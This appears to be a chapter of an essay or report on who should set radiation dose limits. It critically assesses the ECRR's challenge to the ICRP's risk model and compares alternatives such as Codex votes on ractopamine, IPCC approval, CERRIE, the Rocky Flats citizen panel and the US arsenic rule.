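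The ECRR keeps the ICRP's risk per millisievert almost unchanged but calculates higher doses for some exposures. This raises the estimated risk just as a higher risk per millisievert would, but it makes the ECRR's proposed limits look less strict than they are. Its proposed public limit is 0.1 mSv a year, a tenth of the ICRP's. That is a tenfold cut for radiation from outside the body but a 3,000-fold cut for strontium-90, because the ECRR counts each of the ICRP's millisieverts from strontium-90 as 300. For workers, it proposed a limit of 5 mSv a year in 2003 and 2 mSv in 2010. The ECRR accepts that limits like these would severely curtail nuclear power.

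### Where the factor of 300 comes from

Between 1963 and 1992, doctors diagnosed eight cases of lymphoid leukaemia and a related cancer among young people in Seascale, the village beside the Sellafield reprocessing plant in north-west England. National rates would have produced 0.65. On the ICRP's model, Sellafield's discharges could not have caused the excess, because the doses were hundreds of times too small. The ECRR draws the opposite conclusion. It assumes that the discharges did cause the cases, and builds the 300-fold gap into its weighting factors:

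weighting factor = excess cases observed / excess cases the ICRP model predicts

This makes the model fit Seascale by construction, so Seascale cannot count as evidence for it. The formula also gives strange results at very low doses, where it makes radiation from a cleaner plant seem more dangerous. If an infection or chance produces a cluster of cases near a plant that releases almost nothing, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the factor becomes enormous.

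Yamauchi raises an equally awkward problem for the ICRP's side. As more children fall ill, someone who trusts the ICRP's dose estimates must become more confident that radiation is not the cause, because the number of cases rises further above what the dose can explain. More data from Seascale cannot solve this problem for either side, so the factor has to be tested on whether it predicts what happened to other people.

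The ECRR applied its model to United Nations estimates of the doses that the world's population had received up to 1989. It calculated 61.6 million cancer deaths, 1.6 million infant deaths and 1.9 million foetal deaths from nuclear activity since 1945. The ICRP's model gives 1,173,600 cancer deaths for the same doses, although the ICRP warns against calculating deaths by this kind of multiplication.

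The numbers have since become harder to follow. ECRR's *Assessing Radiation Risk* (2026), a paper written for people opposing looser radiation rules, says in its opening summary that errors of up to 1000-fold have killed more than 5 million people since 1950. A page later it puts the toll at more than 500 million. The first figure is only about four times what the ICRP's model gave, a gap far too small to require a 1000-fold error. The second may be arithmetically impossible, because it would account for most or all cancer deaths since 1950. Cancer of every kind now kills about 10 million people a year, and it killed far fewer when the world had a third of its present population.

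The ECRR's account of an opponent's concession has grown in the same way. In 2010 it reported that Valentin, by then retired from the ICRP, had acknowledged hundredfold uncertainties for some internal exposures. According to the 2026 paper, he agreed that the model was possibly wrong by up to a thousandfold.

### Three years of CERRIE

In July 2001 Michael Meacher, Britain's environment minister, announced a committee to examine the risks from radioactive material inside the body. The Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) had twelve members from the nuclear industry, environmental groups, universities and the National Radiological Protection Board. They included Busby and Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign, who shared Busby's views. Dudley Goodhead, a radiation scientist, chaired the committee.

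COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004), by the government's standing committee on radiation and health, reproduces CERRIE's conclusions. CERRIE's members agreed that radiation bodies had paid too little attention to uncertainty. For well-studied substances, the estimated dose to an organ could be two or three times too high or too low. For poorly studied ones, it could be wrong by well over a factor of ten. They also agreed that the ICRP should explain more clearly what its effective dose was for, since a single figure for the whole body can hide very different patterns of exposure. *Nuclear Monitor* (2004), a newsletter for anti-nuclear campaigners, covered both the majority's report and the dissenters', and could fairly describe both as critical of the ICRP.

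The members otherwise split three ways. Busby and Bramhall held that the ICRP understated the risk from man-made substances by 100 to 500 times. One member thought it overstated the risk, because low doses were probably harmless. Most of the others thought its estimates might be off by a modest factor, or saw no good evidence that they were wrong.

CERRIE spent much of its time on Busby's "second event" theory. Strontium-90 decays into yttrium-90, which decays again within days. Busby proposed that the first decay damages a cell and triggers a repair phase in which the cell is unusually vulnerable, so that a second hit a few hours later does far more harm than two separate ones. The committee commissioned Barrie Lambert, a radiation expert at a London hospital, to review the experiments. Lambert couldn't exclude the effect but thought most of the evidence was against it. Members also found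 a flaw in applying the theory to hot particles, because a particle that delivers two well-timed hits to a cell will usually deliver enough hits to kill it.

Fallout from the bomb tests of the 1950s and early 1960s provided a better test, because it put strontium-90 into the milk that children drank across the northern hemisphere. If a factor derived from a handful of cases in one village were right, this exposure should have caused a wave of leukaemia among millions of children. CERRIE found no sign of one in the British records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A later study of eleven large cancer registries found none either.

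The evidence on infants exposed in the womb after the Chernobyl accident is less consistent. The British figures suggested a rise in leukaemia, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. Yamauchi's slides list the increases that the ECRR relied on: 160% in Greece at a dose of 0.2 mSv, 48% in Germany at 0.1 mSv, and over 200% in Wales and Scotland at 0.08 mSv. The largest increase occurred at the smallest dose. Busby explains this by arguing that harm can rise, fall and rise again as the dose grows. That may be true of some cells, but a theory compatible with any order of results is very hard to refute. In Belarus, where doses were highest, one study's results were consistent with the ICRP's estimates.

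Busby and Bramhall asked for a dissenting statement in the committee's final report and the others agreed, but three months of drafting ended in shouting. *The Times* reported that government lawyers had warned all twelve members that they could face libel claims if they published the statement. The committee left it out, saying that the drafts contained factual errors and did not explain the disagreement properly. Marion Hill, a member of the secretariat, resigned and alleged bias in how the chair ran the work. The dissenters published a minority report. Meacher, who had left office in 2003, wrote the introduction and said it was "criminally irresponsible" to keep evidence from public debate.

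Omitting the statement was probably a mistake, even if every objection to the drafts was sound, because it let the ECRR complain of suppression instead of answering criticism. In its 2026 paper, the ECRR says the government shut CERRIE down before the committee had finished its epidemiological work. The dissenters got a fair hearing on the science, but their case failed. COMARE concluded that they had ignored half a century of sound research and overlooked the errors in the work they cited. It also pointed out that the true risk could be lower or higher than the estimate, so a wide margin of error is no reason to expect the true figure to lie at the upper end.

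### What agencies, and two rivers of evidence, say about internal doses

Britain's radiation board answered the ECRR's first report in 2003, calling its method "arbitrary" and without a sound scientific basis. Its successor, the Health Protection Agency, gave a fuller reply in *Risks from Ionising Radiation* (Mobbs, Muirhead and Harrison, 2010). The three were not neutral judges, since their agency endorsed the ICRP's system and supplied some ICRP members, and Muirhead and Harrison had been in the majority on CERRIE. But anyone can check their argument that several groups of people have carried radioactive material inside them for decades.

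Women who painted watch dials with radium swallowed it and developed bone cancer. Hospital patients received injections of Thorotrast, a liquid containing fine thorium oxide particles that made blood vessels visible on X-rays, and many later developed liver cancer or leukaemia. Miners breathed radon. Mobbs and colleagues report that the risks in all these groups match those of the atomic bomb survivors once the calculation includes the ICRP's existing factor of up to 20 for alpha particles. Thorotrast is an especially good test of the ECRR's claim, because it lodges in the liver as the kind of insoluble particle for which the ECRR wants a further factor of 20 to 1,000.

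None of those people swallowed much strontium-90, but villagers on the Techa River in Russia did. From 1949 the Mayak plutonium plant poured waste into the river they drank from. Russian and American researchers who followed about 30,000 of them reported in 2005 that radiation accounted for roughly 31 of 49 leukaemia deaths, excluding a type of leukaemia that radiation hardly affects. That toll is within the range that the bomb survivors' data would suggest. Had strontium-90 been 300 times as dangerous as the ICRP assumes, leukaemia would have killed thousands of the villagers.

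The childhood clusters remain unexplained. A German study published in 2007 found about twice the expected number of leukaemia cases among children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a nuclear power station. The ECRR took this as proof that the plants were to blame. But natural radiation in the same places varies by far more than the plants add, and similar clusters occur where there is no plant. Fallon, a small town in Nevada, had ten cases in two years when one would have been normal, after a large influx of military personnel. Some epidemiologists suspect an infection that spreads when newcomers arrive in an isolated place, as they do when someone builds a reactor, but nobody has identified the infection.

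The French radiation institute, IRSN, published its opinion of the ECRR's first report in November 2005. The ECRR and the Health Protection Agency agree on little else, but they describe this opinion similarly. By the ECRR's account, IRSN found its concerns about the ICRP's model well founded but criticised the scientific basis of the replacement. By the Health Protection Agency's account, IRSN considered the ECRR's proposals "poorly founded and unhelpful", judged the ICRP's method the best available and wanted more research on internal doses. IRSN therefore accepted many of the ECRR's questions but rejected its proposed model. France still has a practical reason to ask these questions, because its national plan for radioactive waste required monitoring of research on the effects of very low doses. That requirement led to IRSN's *Synthèse des connaissances actuelles sur les risques sanitaires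 des faibles doses* (2024).

The ECRR also cites court cases in support of its model, stating in its 2010 report that British nuclear test veterans now "routinely" win pension cases using its arguments. Some veterans have won, but a tribunal under Mr Justice Blake rejected a group of their appeals in 2016, including some from veterans whom Busby had represented. Even a long run of victories would prove little about the model. A veteran who claims a war pension more than seven years after leaving the forces need only raise a reasonable doubt, on reliable evidence, that service caused the illness. This rule is generous to people whom the state put at risk, and a claimant can meet it without showing that the ICRP is wrong by a factor of 300 or even two.

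### 310,000 nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) provides a check independent of both the bomb survivors and the ECRR. David Richardson, Dominique Laurier and colleagues followed nearly 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, about 28,000 of whom had died of solid cancers by the 2023 results. Most had worn badges that recorded their doses over many years. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (for gamma rays, a gray is equal to a sievert), with a statistical range of 27% to 77%.

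The study needed a third of a million people to measure the effect because the average exposed worker had received only about 20 mSv over a career. At that dose, the slope implies about 1% more deaths from solid cancer, or roughly 300 deaths in the study.

The bomb survivors' data give a slope broadly similar to the workers', but the ICRP halves it for low doses. That would mean the ICRP understates the risk to workers by a factor of about two. When the researchers looked only at workers with less than 100 milligrays, the slope roughly doubled but became less certain, so the ICRP could be understating the risk by a factor of as much as four. If a government accepted the higher figure and kept its view of tolerable risk, the public limit would fall from 1 mSv to about 0.25 mSv. This serious criticism of the ICRP comes from two members of its own committee on radiation effects.

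The ECRR says the same study reveals an error of at least 50-fold, citing comments that Busby sent to the journal. He sees a sharp peak in risk among workers with very low doses, on top of the gentler slope. If the true slope were 50 times as steep as the survivors', the average worker in the study would have been about 50% more likely to die of solid cancer than an unexposed colleague, and a smaller study would have been enough to detect the increase. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the ECRR's own model, which gives ordinary external radiation a factor of 1.

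INWORKS has limits as a test. It includes no children, and its badges measured penetrating radiation from outside the body, so it can't directly settle what strontium or plutonium does inside. In comments published by ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, a French trade union objected that the French part of an earlier study of workers in 15 countries left out subcontractors. According to the union, subcontractors had received 80% of the dose in the country's nuclear power industry for some twenty years. Leaving them out does not necessarily distort the risk per millisievert, but it means the study doesn't cover the people with the most at stake. The union read the 15-country results as showing a risk three to four times the ICRP's figure, which is much closer to what INWORKS later found than anything the ECRR has proposed.

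### Dissenters who want looser limits

The opposite camp has more senior scientists and a simpler message. The French academies of science and medicine published a joint report, *Dose-effect relationships and estimation of the carcinogenic effects of low doses* (Aurengo, Averbeck and colleagues, 2005). Epidemiologists know a good deal about doses from 0.2 to 5 sieverts, but a medical X-ray examination delivers between 0.1 and 20 millisieverts. The academies doubted that anyone should draw a straight line from the higher doses to the lower ones, since cells repair damage and may cope better when there is less of it. A year later, a committee of the American national academies reviewed much the same evidence and kept the straight line.

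COMARE answered the threshold argument with an analogy. If 100,000 people share water containing enough cyanide to kill six, everybody lives. But if six cyanide pills are mixed with 99,994 harmless ones and each person takes one, six people die. Radiation delivers its energy in packets, so COMARE thought it sensible to assume that it works like the pills, while admitting that this is difficult or impossible to prove. It had used the same reasoning to oppose an ICRP proposal to stop adding up small doses over large populations. On that issue it agreed with the ECRR, which considers it immoral to leave deaths from such doses uncounted.

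The three petitions that the NRC received in 2015 (PRM-20-28 to 20-30) came from this camp. Carol Marcus, a professor of nuclear medicine in Los Angeles, filed the first, and Mark Miller, a radiation protection specialist, filed the second. Mohan Doss, a medical physicist, filed the third for a group called Scientists for Accurate Radiation Information. They had a good humanitarian argument that fear of small doses can itself do harm. By the official count, more than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture have died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, many of them old people moved out of hospitals and care homes.

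The petitioners' proposed limits are much higher than that argument can justify. They wanted to allow everyone, including children, 100 mSv a year. As Mobbs and colleagues note, an analysis of the bomb survivors put any threshold for solid cancer no higher than 85 mSv, a dose that a person at the proposed limit could pass within the first year. The Oxford Survey of Childhood Cancers found more cancer among children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy, at doses of about 10 mSv. INWORKS also found a rising risk among workers who had received less than 100 milligrays over their careers. The petitioners could reply that such studies might have missed some other cause, but they were asking the NRC to rely on a benefit from radiation that is even harder to demonstrate.

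Someone also filed the ECRR's 2010 report as a public comment on the petitions, and the NRC's copy bears all three petition numbers. The NRC therefore had one case for a public limit of 100 mSv a year and another for 0.1 mSv, each from scientists who thought the ICRP had ignored the evidence. It refused the petitions in 2021 and kept the limit at 1 mSv. Falling between two extremes doesn't make a limit right, and each camp can argue that the other makes the ICRP look moderate. The NRC had a better reason to keep the limit, because the studies of people fit neither extreme. It has kept the linear model since, even after the 2025 presidential order to reconsider it.

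### ICNIRP's challenger

The limits for phone masts have a rival committee too. In 2022 a group of scientists formed the International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields (ICBE-EMF), with Ronald Melnick, formerly a toxicologist at the US National Toxicology Program, as its first chair. In its first paper, the commission disputed 14 assumptions behind the limits set by ICNIRP and the American communications regulator. Among other things, it objected that the limits derive from experiments around 1980 in which a few monkeys and rats stopped working for food after less than an hour of exposure. Such experiments provide little evidence about how decades of exposure affect people.

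The ICBE-EMF published its criticism in a scientific journal and focused on assumptions that other researchers can test, which makes it a more useful opponent than the ECRR. However, its members already shared a view when they joined, which is the same weakness that critics find in ICNIRP. A 2024 systematic review commissioned by WHO found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer, while another in 2025 found strong evidence of certain tumours in male rats exposed to radio waves. Each commission can cite one of these reviews, and a health ministry has to decide how much weight to give tumours in rats against decades of human cancer records.

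### Whether the rivals have been useful, and to whom they answer

Alice Stewart's case is the best argument for listening to dissenters. In the 1950s she ran the first stage of the Oxford survey and reported that X-raying pregnant women gave some of their children cancer. Many doctors and radiation specialists dismissed the finding for about two decades. In 2010 a Health Protection Agency report cited her survey as evidence on the risk to children exposed in the womb and rejected the claims of the ECRR, which she had chaired.

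Edward Radford, to whose memory the ECRR dedicated its 2010 report, had a similar experience. He chaired an American committee on radiation risk that broke up in 1979 over his preference for a linear model, and he published a dissent. Its successor adopted a linear model for solid cancers in 1990. Stewart had disagreed with her colleagues about the danger of a particular practice, and Radford disagreed with his about the shape of the dose-response curve. More data eventually supported them both, and neither position depended on the accepted risk being wrong by a factor of hundreds.

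The ECRR's record on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, shows that a rival committee can be useful even when its number is wrong. The ICRP treats tritium's radiation as no more damaging than X-rays, while the ECRR wanted to multiply the dose by 10 to 30. After members of CERRIE disagreed about this, COMARE recommended a separate review, and in 2007 the British government advisers who conducted it suggested a factor of 2. The ECRR had found a real weakness but exaggerated it at least fivefold, and without its complaint the review might never have happened. The ICRP has kept its factor of 1. CERRIE had more success with its request for clearer advice on effective dose. In 2021 the ICRP published a report on how to use its dose quantities, with Harrison of the CERRIE majority as lead author.

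The ECRR's ethical argument doesn't depend on its numbers, so a reader can accept it and still reject the committee's factor of 300. The committee argues that nobody may release radioactivity without the consent of the people it reaches, because even the smallest dose carries some risk of death. Yamauchi repeats an illustration from its 2003 report. If a man checked into a London hotel with a shotgun and told the police he meant to shoot 60 people, they would arrest him at once, although the risk to each Londoner was only about 1 in 100,000. A defender of the ICRP would answer that a hospital or a power station offers London something in return, while the gunman doesn't. Still, the ECRR states its moral premises more openly than most official documents on dose limits do.

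It is much harder to call the ECRR accountable. It appointed itself, as the ICRP's founders did, and neither governments nor the public elect its members. The Green politicians who helped start it had won seats in the European Parliament, but their voters did not choose the committee. It would also have to pass the tests that its supporters apply to the ICRP. Its proposed limits rest partly on a belief, stated in the 2010 report, that nuclear power costs too much once the harm to health is included. That is a legitimate opinion about energy policy, but no one voted on it or on the ICRP's judgement of what is tolerable.

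Criticism has had little visible effect on the ECRR's numbers. It published a total of 61.6 million deaths in 2003 and repeated it in 2010, after CERRIE, COMARE, IRSN and the British radiation board had all found fault with the model behind it. In the 2026 paper, the ECRR says that journals have rejected or reviewed one of Busby's studies of childhood leukaemia more than ten times, and it blames the reviewers, since "a child could see the effect". The ICRP has been slow and sometimes secretive, but it did raise its risk estimates when new evidence on bomb survivors and radon required it.

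In March 2011 Busby used the ECRR's model to predict more than 400,000 extra cancers among the roughly 11 million people living within 200 kilometres of the Fukushima plant, about half of them within ten years. Japan's cancer registries have shown no rise of that size. The ECRR cites as support the several hundred thyroid cancers found among young people in the prefecture, but doctors found these by screening some 300,000 healthy children with ultrasound, which detects many small tumours that would never have caused symptoms. Governments follow the ICRP, so its mistakes affect workers and patients. Few governments have ever acted on the ECRR's figures, so its mistakes mainly affect people who believe those figures, such as parents in Fukushima deciding whether it was safe to stay.

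## Whether governments, mixed committees or citizens would decide better

The ICRP's faults matter less if every feasible replacement has worse ones. This is the idea behind Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit. Governments, panels of opposing experts and local residents have all helped to set or check limits on radiation or chemicals, so their results can be compared with the ICRP's.

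### A residue limit that won by two votes

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. It acts somewhat like adrenaline, so the main worry for people who eat the meat is the effect on the heart. In 2004, JECFA, which advises Codex on such drugs, set a safe intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight a day.

The crucial evidence in JECFA's evaluation, available on the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM, was a study in which six healthy men took rising doses. A dose of 5 milligrams, or about 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, had no apparent effect. At 15 milligrams, the men's hearts beat about 20 times a minute faster, and one man left the study after the 25 milligram dose because it affected his heart. To set the safe amount, JECFA divided the 67 micrograms by a safety factor of 50 and rounded down. It confirmed the result in 2006. In 2010 it estimated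 that someone who ate a standard daily basket of meat and offal would take in about half the safe amount.

EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, concluded in 2009 that the study of six men could not support a safe intake level. JECFA's secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed the published evaluation rather than the original data. China raised a separate scientific objection about residues in pig lungs. According to the Codex session report posted by the University of Reading (2011), JECFA answered that people eat lung in place of other meat, so even higher residues there did not suggest a health concern.

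Other objections had little to do with toxicology. Many countries did not allow farmers to give healthy animals drugs merely to make them grow, and their delegates wanted Codex to consider what consumers thought. The countries that wanted the limits argued that Codex had to follow the science because trade law gave its standards legal weight. These countries also had money at stake. *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, in Food Safety News, calls the eventual vote a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada.

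Codex tries to decide by consensus and may vote only after every effort to reach one has failed. In 2011 the United States asked for a vote on the limits, and delegates spent much of the debate on whether they had tried hard enough to agree, which they also put to a vote. The table takes the 2011 results from Alemanno and Capodieci's *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (2012), the 2012 results from USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), and a later vote on zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, from Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

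| Year | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Use a secret ballot? | 64 | 54 |
| 2011 | Go on to vote on the ractopamine limits? | 59 | 68 |
| 2012 | Use a secret ballot? | 92 | 41 |
| 2012 | Go on to vote on the ractopamine limits? | 68 | 64 |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits? | 69 | 67 |
| 2023 | Adopt the zilpaterol limits? | 88 | 49 |

The limits adopted in 2012 allowed 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). They passed by two votes, with seven countries abstaining.

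This procedure gave governments the say that they lack at the ICRP, but it was democratic only in a limited sense. Each state has one vote, whatever its population. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India and Russia among the delegations that sided with the EU, and the opponents together had more than 3 billion of the world's 7 billion people. The ballot was also secret, at the EU's request, so citizens could not hold their government responsible for its vote unless it disclosed how it had voted.

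The vote did little to win acceptance for the limits. The EU kept its ban, and the Council of the European Union warned in a draft of the EU's official response, *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), that slim majorities damaged the credibility of Codex standards. China also kept its ban, and the American pork producers' association was still complaining about it thirteen years later (NPPC, 2025). About 27 countries permitted ractopamine residues in 2011, and a little over 30 now accept pork from pigs that received it. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but they don't suggest that the vote changed many governments' minds.

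A larger majority made no obvious difference in 2023, when the limits for zilpaterol won 64% of the votes cast for or against them and the EU again refused to accept meat from treated animals. According to Leprêtre (2024), countries including China, Thailand and Norway joined the EU in firmly opposing the limits. China's delegation called the result "the second time we witnessed the failure of Codex".

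Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, blames the dispute on Codex's link with trade law. Codex once resembled a club of senior food officials who worked by consensus, but since 1995 its members have had to consider the lawsuits a standard might allow. Codex is therefore a slightly unfair comparison for the ICRP, whose limits carry no such threat. Governments might fight less if they voted on dose limits without any trade penalty. But they might also discover that they disagree about tolerable risk, a subject many of them have been able to avoid because the ICRP decides in private.

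The EU wanted Codex to suspend work on standards that lacked consensus, and some of its members wanted to require a large majority for any vote. Such rules would protect the losing side but leave some questions open for decades. By 2012, Codex's limits for a hormone that increases milk production in cows had been on hold at the final step for 17 years.

### Governments that approve the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets governments approve a statement of the science and leaves the choice of a limit to other negotiations. Scientists write its long reports, and delegates from its member governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. By custom, according to the notes to Ayal and colleagues, delegates can't change a summary without the consent of the relevant chapter's lead authors. Once a working group has approved its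 report, the full panel can only accept or reject it as a whole. Scientists can therefore keep false statements out of the summary, but because approval requires consensus, a determined government can usually block accurate ones.

In 2016, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of these summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. This fits the defenders' view that delegates mostly ask for explanations. But governments can also cut a great deal when the text touches on who should pay for climate policy. In Berlin in 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, reported that they also deleted almost three-quarters of the text summarising that chapter, including nearly all the examples. The deleted material remained in the full chapters.

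In return, governments are supposed to find it harder to dispute findings they have approved. This works only up to a point. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

UNSCEAR already does something similar for radiation. Its secretariat and outside consultants draft reviews, and delegations of scientists from about thirty states discuss and approve them before they go to the UN General Assembly. UNSCEAR recommends no limits, so governments have less reason to fight over what it publishes. Its members did fight over a policy recommendation in 1958, when the Soviet delegation wanted the first report to call for an end to nuclear tests and the majority refused. Both sides had the same evidence about fallout,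 and three of the member states were testing bombs.

If the General Assembly asked UNSCEAR to set dose limits, foreign and energy ministries would probably start instructing their delegations, and the committee's scientific reviews could suffer. Government approval of the science also does not answer the main political objection to the ICRP, because delegations could agree on the risk from a millisievert without anyone having agreed that a power station may impose that risk.

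### What critics achieved inside CERRIE

CERRIE, the British committee on internal radiation, tested whether a body can gain credibility by giving seats to its fiercest critics. Officials first called it a "consultative exercise", which more accurately described what it could do. The environment minister chose the members, who ranged from people in the nuclear industry to supporters of the ECRR, and one secretariat served them all. Their instructions were to set out their different views, try to agree, and explain clearly why if they couldn't.

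CERRIE was reasonably independent. It reported to COMARE, whose chairman observed every meeting but took no part in the discussions. The environment department paid half of its funding, and the other half came from the health department's budget for radiation research. COMARE later questioned that use of research money, since the health department's programme had shrunk from about £2 million a year in the late 1980s to less than £1 million.

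The arrangement worked well for finding out where the two sides disagreed. It produced the agreement on uncertainty in internal doses and led to the separate review of tritium. An ordinary committee of people with similar views might never have spent so long on those questions.

The mixed committee did little to change its members' minds. COMARE's chairman thought that members at both extremes kept their original opinions, and that some were reluctant to consider data other than their own. The committee's instructions gave them little reason to do otherwise. A better design would have asked each side to write down, before looking at the data on fallout, what result would count against its theory. This approach, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration, makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

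The breakdown over the dissenting statement also came partly from the rules. Two members wrote a long separate report, and when the other members rejected it, the two withdrew their agreement to the main report. COMARE blamed the dissenters and thought they should have added their reasons point by point. But the majority should never have had the power to decide whether a dissent was good enough to print. A dissenting supreme court judge needs nobody's approval to publish. CERRIE could have set a page limit at the start, paid a lawyer to check each side's text for libel, and printed both.

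COMARE preferred an earlier exercise for the Food Standards Agency, published in 2001, which also brought together industry and environmental groups. Participants only had to identify their disagreements and the research that might settle them. COMARE's chairman had run the exercise, so he was not a fully independent judge of its success, but the narrower task does seem to suit a divided group better. Neither this group nor CERRIE chose a limit. If CERRIE's members had also needed to agree on how much risk was tolerable, they would probably have been even less likely to finish.

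### Residents near a plutonium plant

From the 1950s to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, and some of the plutonium ended up in the soil. In October 1996 the US Energy Department and its regulators decided how much could stay there. They set one of the main levels that would trigger a cleanup at 651 picocuries of plutonium per gram of soil. (A picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute.)

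Local governments, campaigners and the site's citizens' advisory board asked for an independent review of both the radiation dose that the agencies considered acceptable and the calculation that converted this dose into an amount of plutonium. The Rocky Flats Stewardship Council's *Citizens Advisory Board* page lists the board's 1997 recommendation for an independent review. The Energy Department eventually agreed to a review of the calculation only.

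A panel of technical specialists and local people with no technical training oversaw the review and worked with a consulting firm, RAC, for 18 months. In early 2000 RAC recommended 35 picocuries per gram, partly because it assumed that a family might one day ranch the land and that a grass fire could send plutonium into the air. In 2003 the agencies lowered their level to 50 for the top three feet of soil, a thirteenth of the earlier figure, and allowed much more plutonium deeper down. RAC's *Rocky Flats Soil Action Level Project* describes its recommendations as the basis for the cleanup, which slightly overstates their influence, since the agencies allowed more than 35 even near the surface.

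The panel influenced a judgement about tolerable risk even though the Energy Department had tried to keep that question out of the review. Whether to plan for a ranching family or an occasional visitor depends on what people want the land to be used for, and local people have as good a claim to answer that as any physicist. But federal taxpayers paid about $7 billion for the cleanup, and those in other states had no seat on the panel. People who bear the risk but pay little of the cost will tend to prefer a very strict limit.

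Their influence also ended once the agencies had set the level. *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats*, a 2006 report by Congress's audit office, criticised the Energy Department for not independently reviewing the quality of the data that showed whether the cleanup had worked. Without that review, residents had less assurance that the soil met the limit, however strict it was.

Taiwan let far more people take part in its decision on ractopamine. It isn't a member of Codex, so it had no vote there in 2012. Under American pressure, it adopted a limit for beef that year that matched the Codex figure, but it kept its ban for pork (Taipei Times, 2018). The government lifted the pork ban in January 2021. In a referendum that December, 51% of voters rejected a proposal to restore it, on a turnout of about 41%. The vote gave the drug a more direct mandate than any ICRP limit has had. It is less clear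 that voters were judging the risk, because the two main parties had swapped positions since 2012 and the government had told voters that a ban would damage relations with the United States.

The ICRP has encouraged a more modest kind of participation, called the "co-expertise process", in which specialists and residents of contaminated areas measure radiation together and decide what to do about it. It drew on work after the Chernobyl accident and in Suetsugi, a community affected by the Fukushima accident. In *The scientific foundations of the co-expertise process*, Murakami, Lochard and Schneider (2026) argue that it produces measures that meet local needs. Lochard and Schneider both belong to the ICRP and helped to develop the approach, so they are not impartial. But they acknowledge that the ICRP took more than 20 years to put stakeholder involvement into its general recommendations,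 because many specialists expected laypeople to propose unrealistic solutions and cause delays.

Murakami and colleagues also describe deciding how much risk to accept as one of the "complex societal value judgments" in risk management. In the process they describe, residents have a say in how to reduce their doses, but the ICRP still recommends the limits.

### Estimates at several limits and a separate choice

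Experts could instead estimate the harm at several possible limits and leave the choice to someone voters can remove, either directly or through the politicians who appoint that person. The United States did roughly this when it lowered its limit for arsenic in drinking water. Congress had required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the costs and benefits of the options, and the EPA published its estimates in January 2001.

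| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Bladder and lung cancers prevented each year | Yearly cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 to 20 | 67 to 77 |
| 10 | 37 to 56 | 180 to 206 |
| 5 | 51 to 100 | 415 to 472 |
| 3 | 57 to 138 | 698 to 792 |

The EPA first proposed a limit of 5, then chose 10. Lowering the limit from 20 to 10 would prevent roughly 18 to 36 more cancers a year and cost an extra 115 to 130 million dollars. Lowering it again to 5 would prevent another 14 to 45 and cost a further 235 to 265 million. Someone could accept all of the science and still think the lower limit was worth the money.

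Politicians intervened in the US limit on arsenic in drinking water. In March 2001 the new Bush administration suspended the rule and sent the science back for another review, which found that the EPA had underestimated the cancer risk. The House of Representatives voted in July against weakening the limit, and in October the EPA's administrator, a presidential appointee, confirmed it at 10 micrograms per litre, the same as WHO's figure. This suggests that an international figure can influence even a government that does its own analysis.

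When experts draw up a table of possible limits and a minister chooses among them, the experts keep some influence over the outcome because they decide which limits to include. A wide range of estimates also lets the minister choose whichever end suits. The US National Research Council recommended in 1983 that agencies keep risk assessment distinct from decisions about risk, but it advised against assigning the two tasks to separate organisations. Assessors who never talk to decision-makers may spend years on a question that nobody needs answered.

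For radiation, the ICRP has already done much of the work governments would need to choose a limit themselves. Its 1990 recommendations estimated a worker's chance of dying from a cancer caused by radiation after a whole career at various yearly doses. The chance was 1.8% at 10 mSv a year, 3.6% at 20, 5.3% at 30 and 8.6% at 50. The Main Commission then chose 20 mSv itself. It could instead have published the same figures with the likely costs, said which limit it preferred and why, and asked governments to choose.

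### What each arrangement gives up

The table compares these arrangements with the ICRP on the three grounds of legitimacy.

| Arrangement | Input: who had a say | Procedure: what outsiders could see or contest | Output: what came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP | Members decide; anyone may comment | Published reasoning, private elections | Limits that most countries use |
| Codex vote on ractopamine | Governments, one vote each | Reported debate, secret ballot | A limit that the EU and China reject |
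| IPCC approval | Governments, each able to hold up the text | Full reports remain available | An agreed summary with some gaps, and no limit |
| CERRIE | Opposing experts whom a minister chose | Disagreements aired, dissent left out | Better questions, and no limit |
| Rocky Flats panel | Local people and officials | Independent calculation, but no review of the acceptable dose | A much stricter level for surface soil |
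| US arsenic rule | Voters, through Congress and the president | Costs and benefits of each option | A limit at a fifth of the old one, after long delay |

Codex and the IPCC give governments the strongest role, and both make it easier for states to block or dilute a result. The Rocky Flats panel gave the people most at risk real influence, but it dealt with a single site, and its method would be hard to use for a limit that applies to every hospital and reactor in the world. A referendum can reach everybody in a country, although most voters will know less about the subject than the panel did after 18 months.

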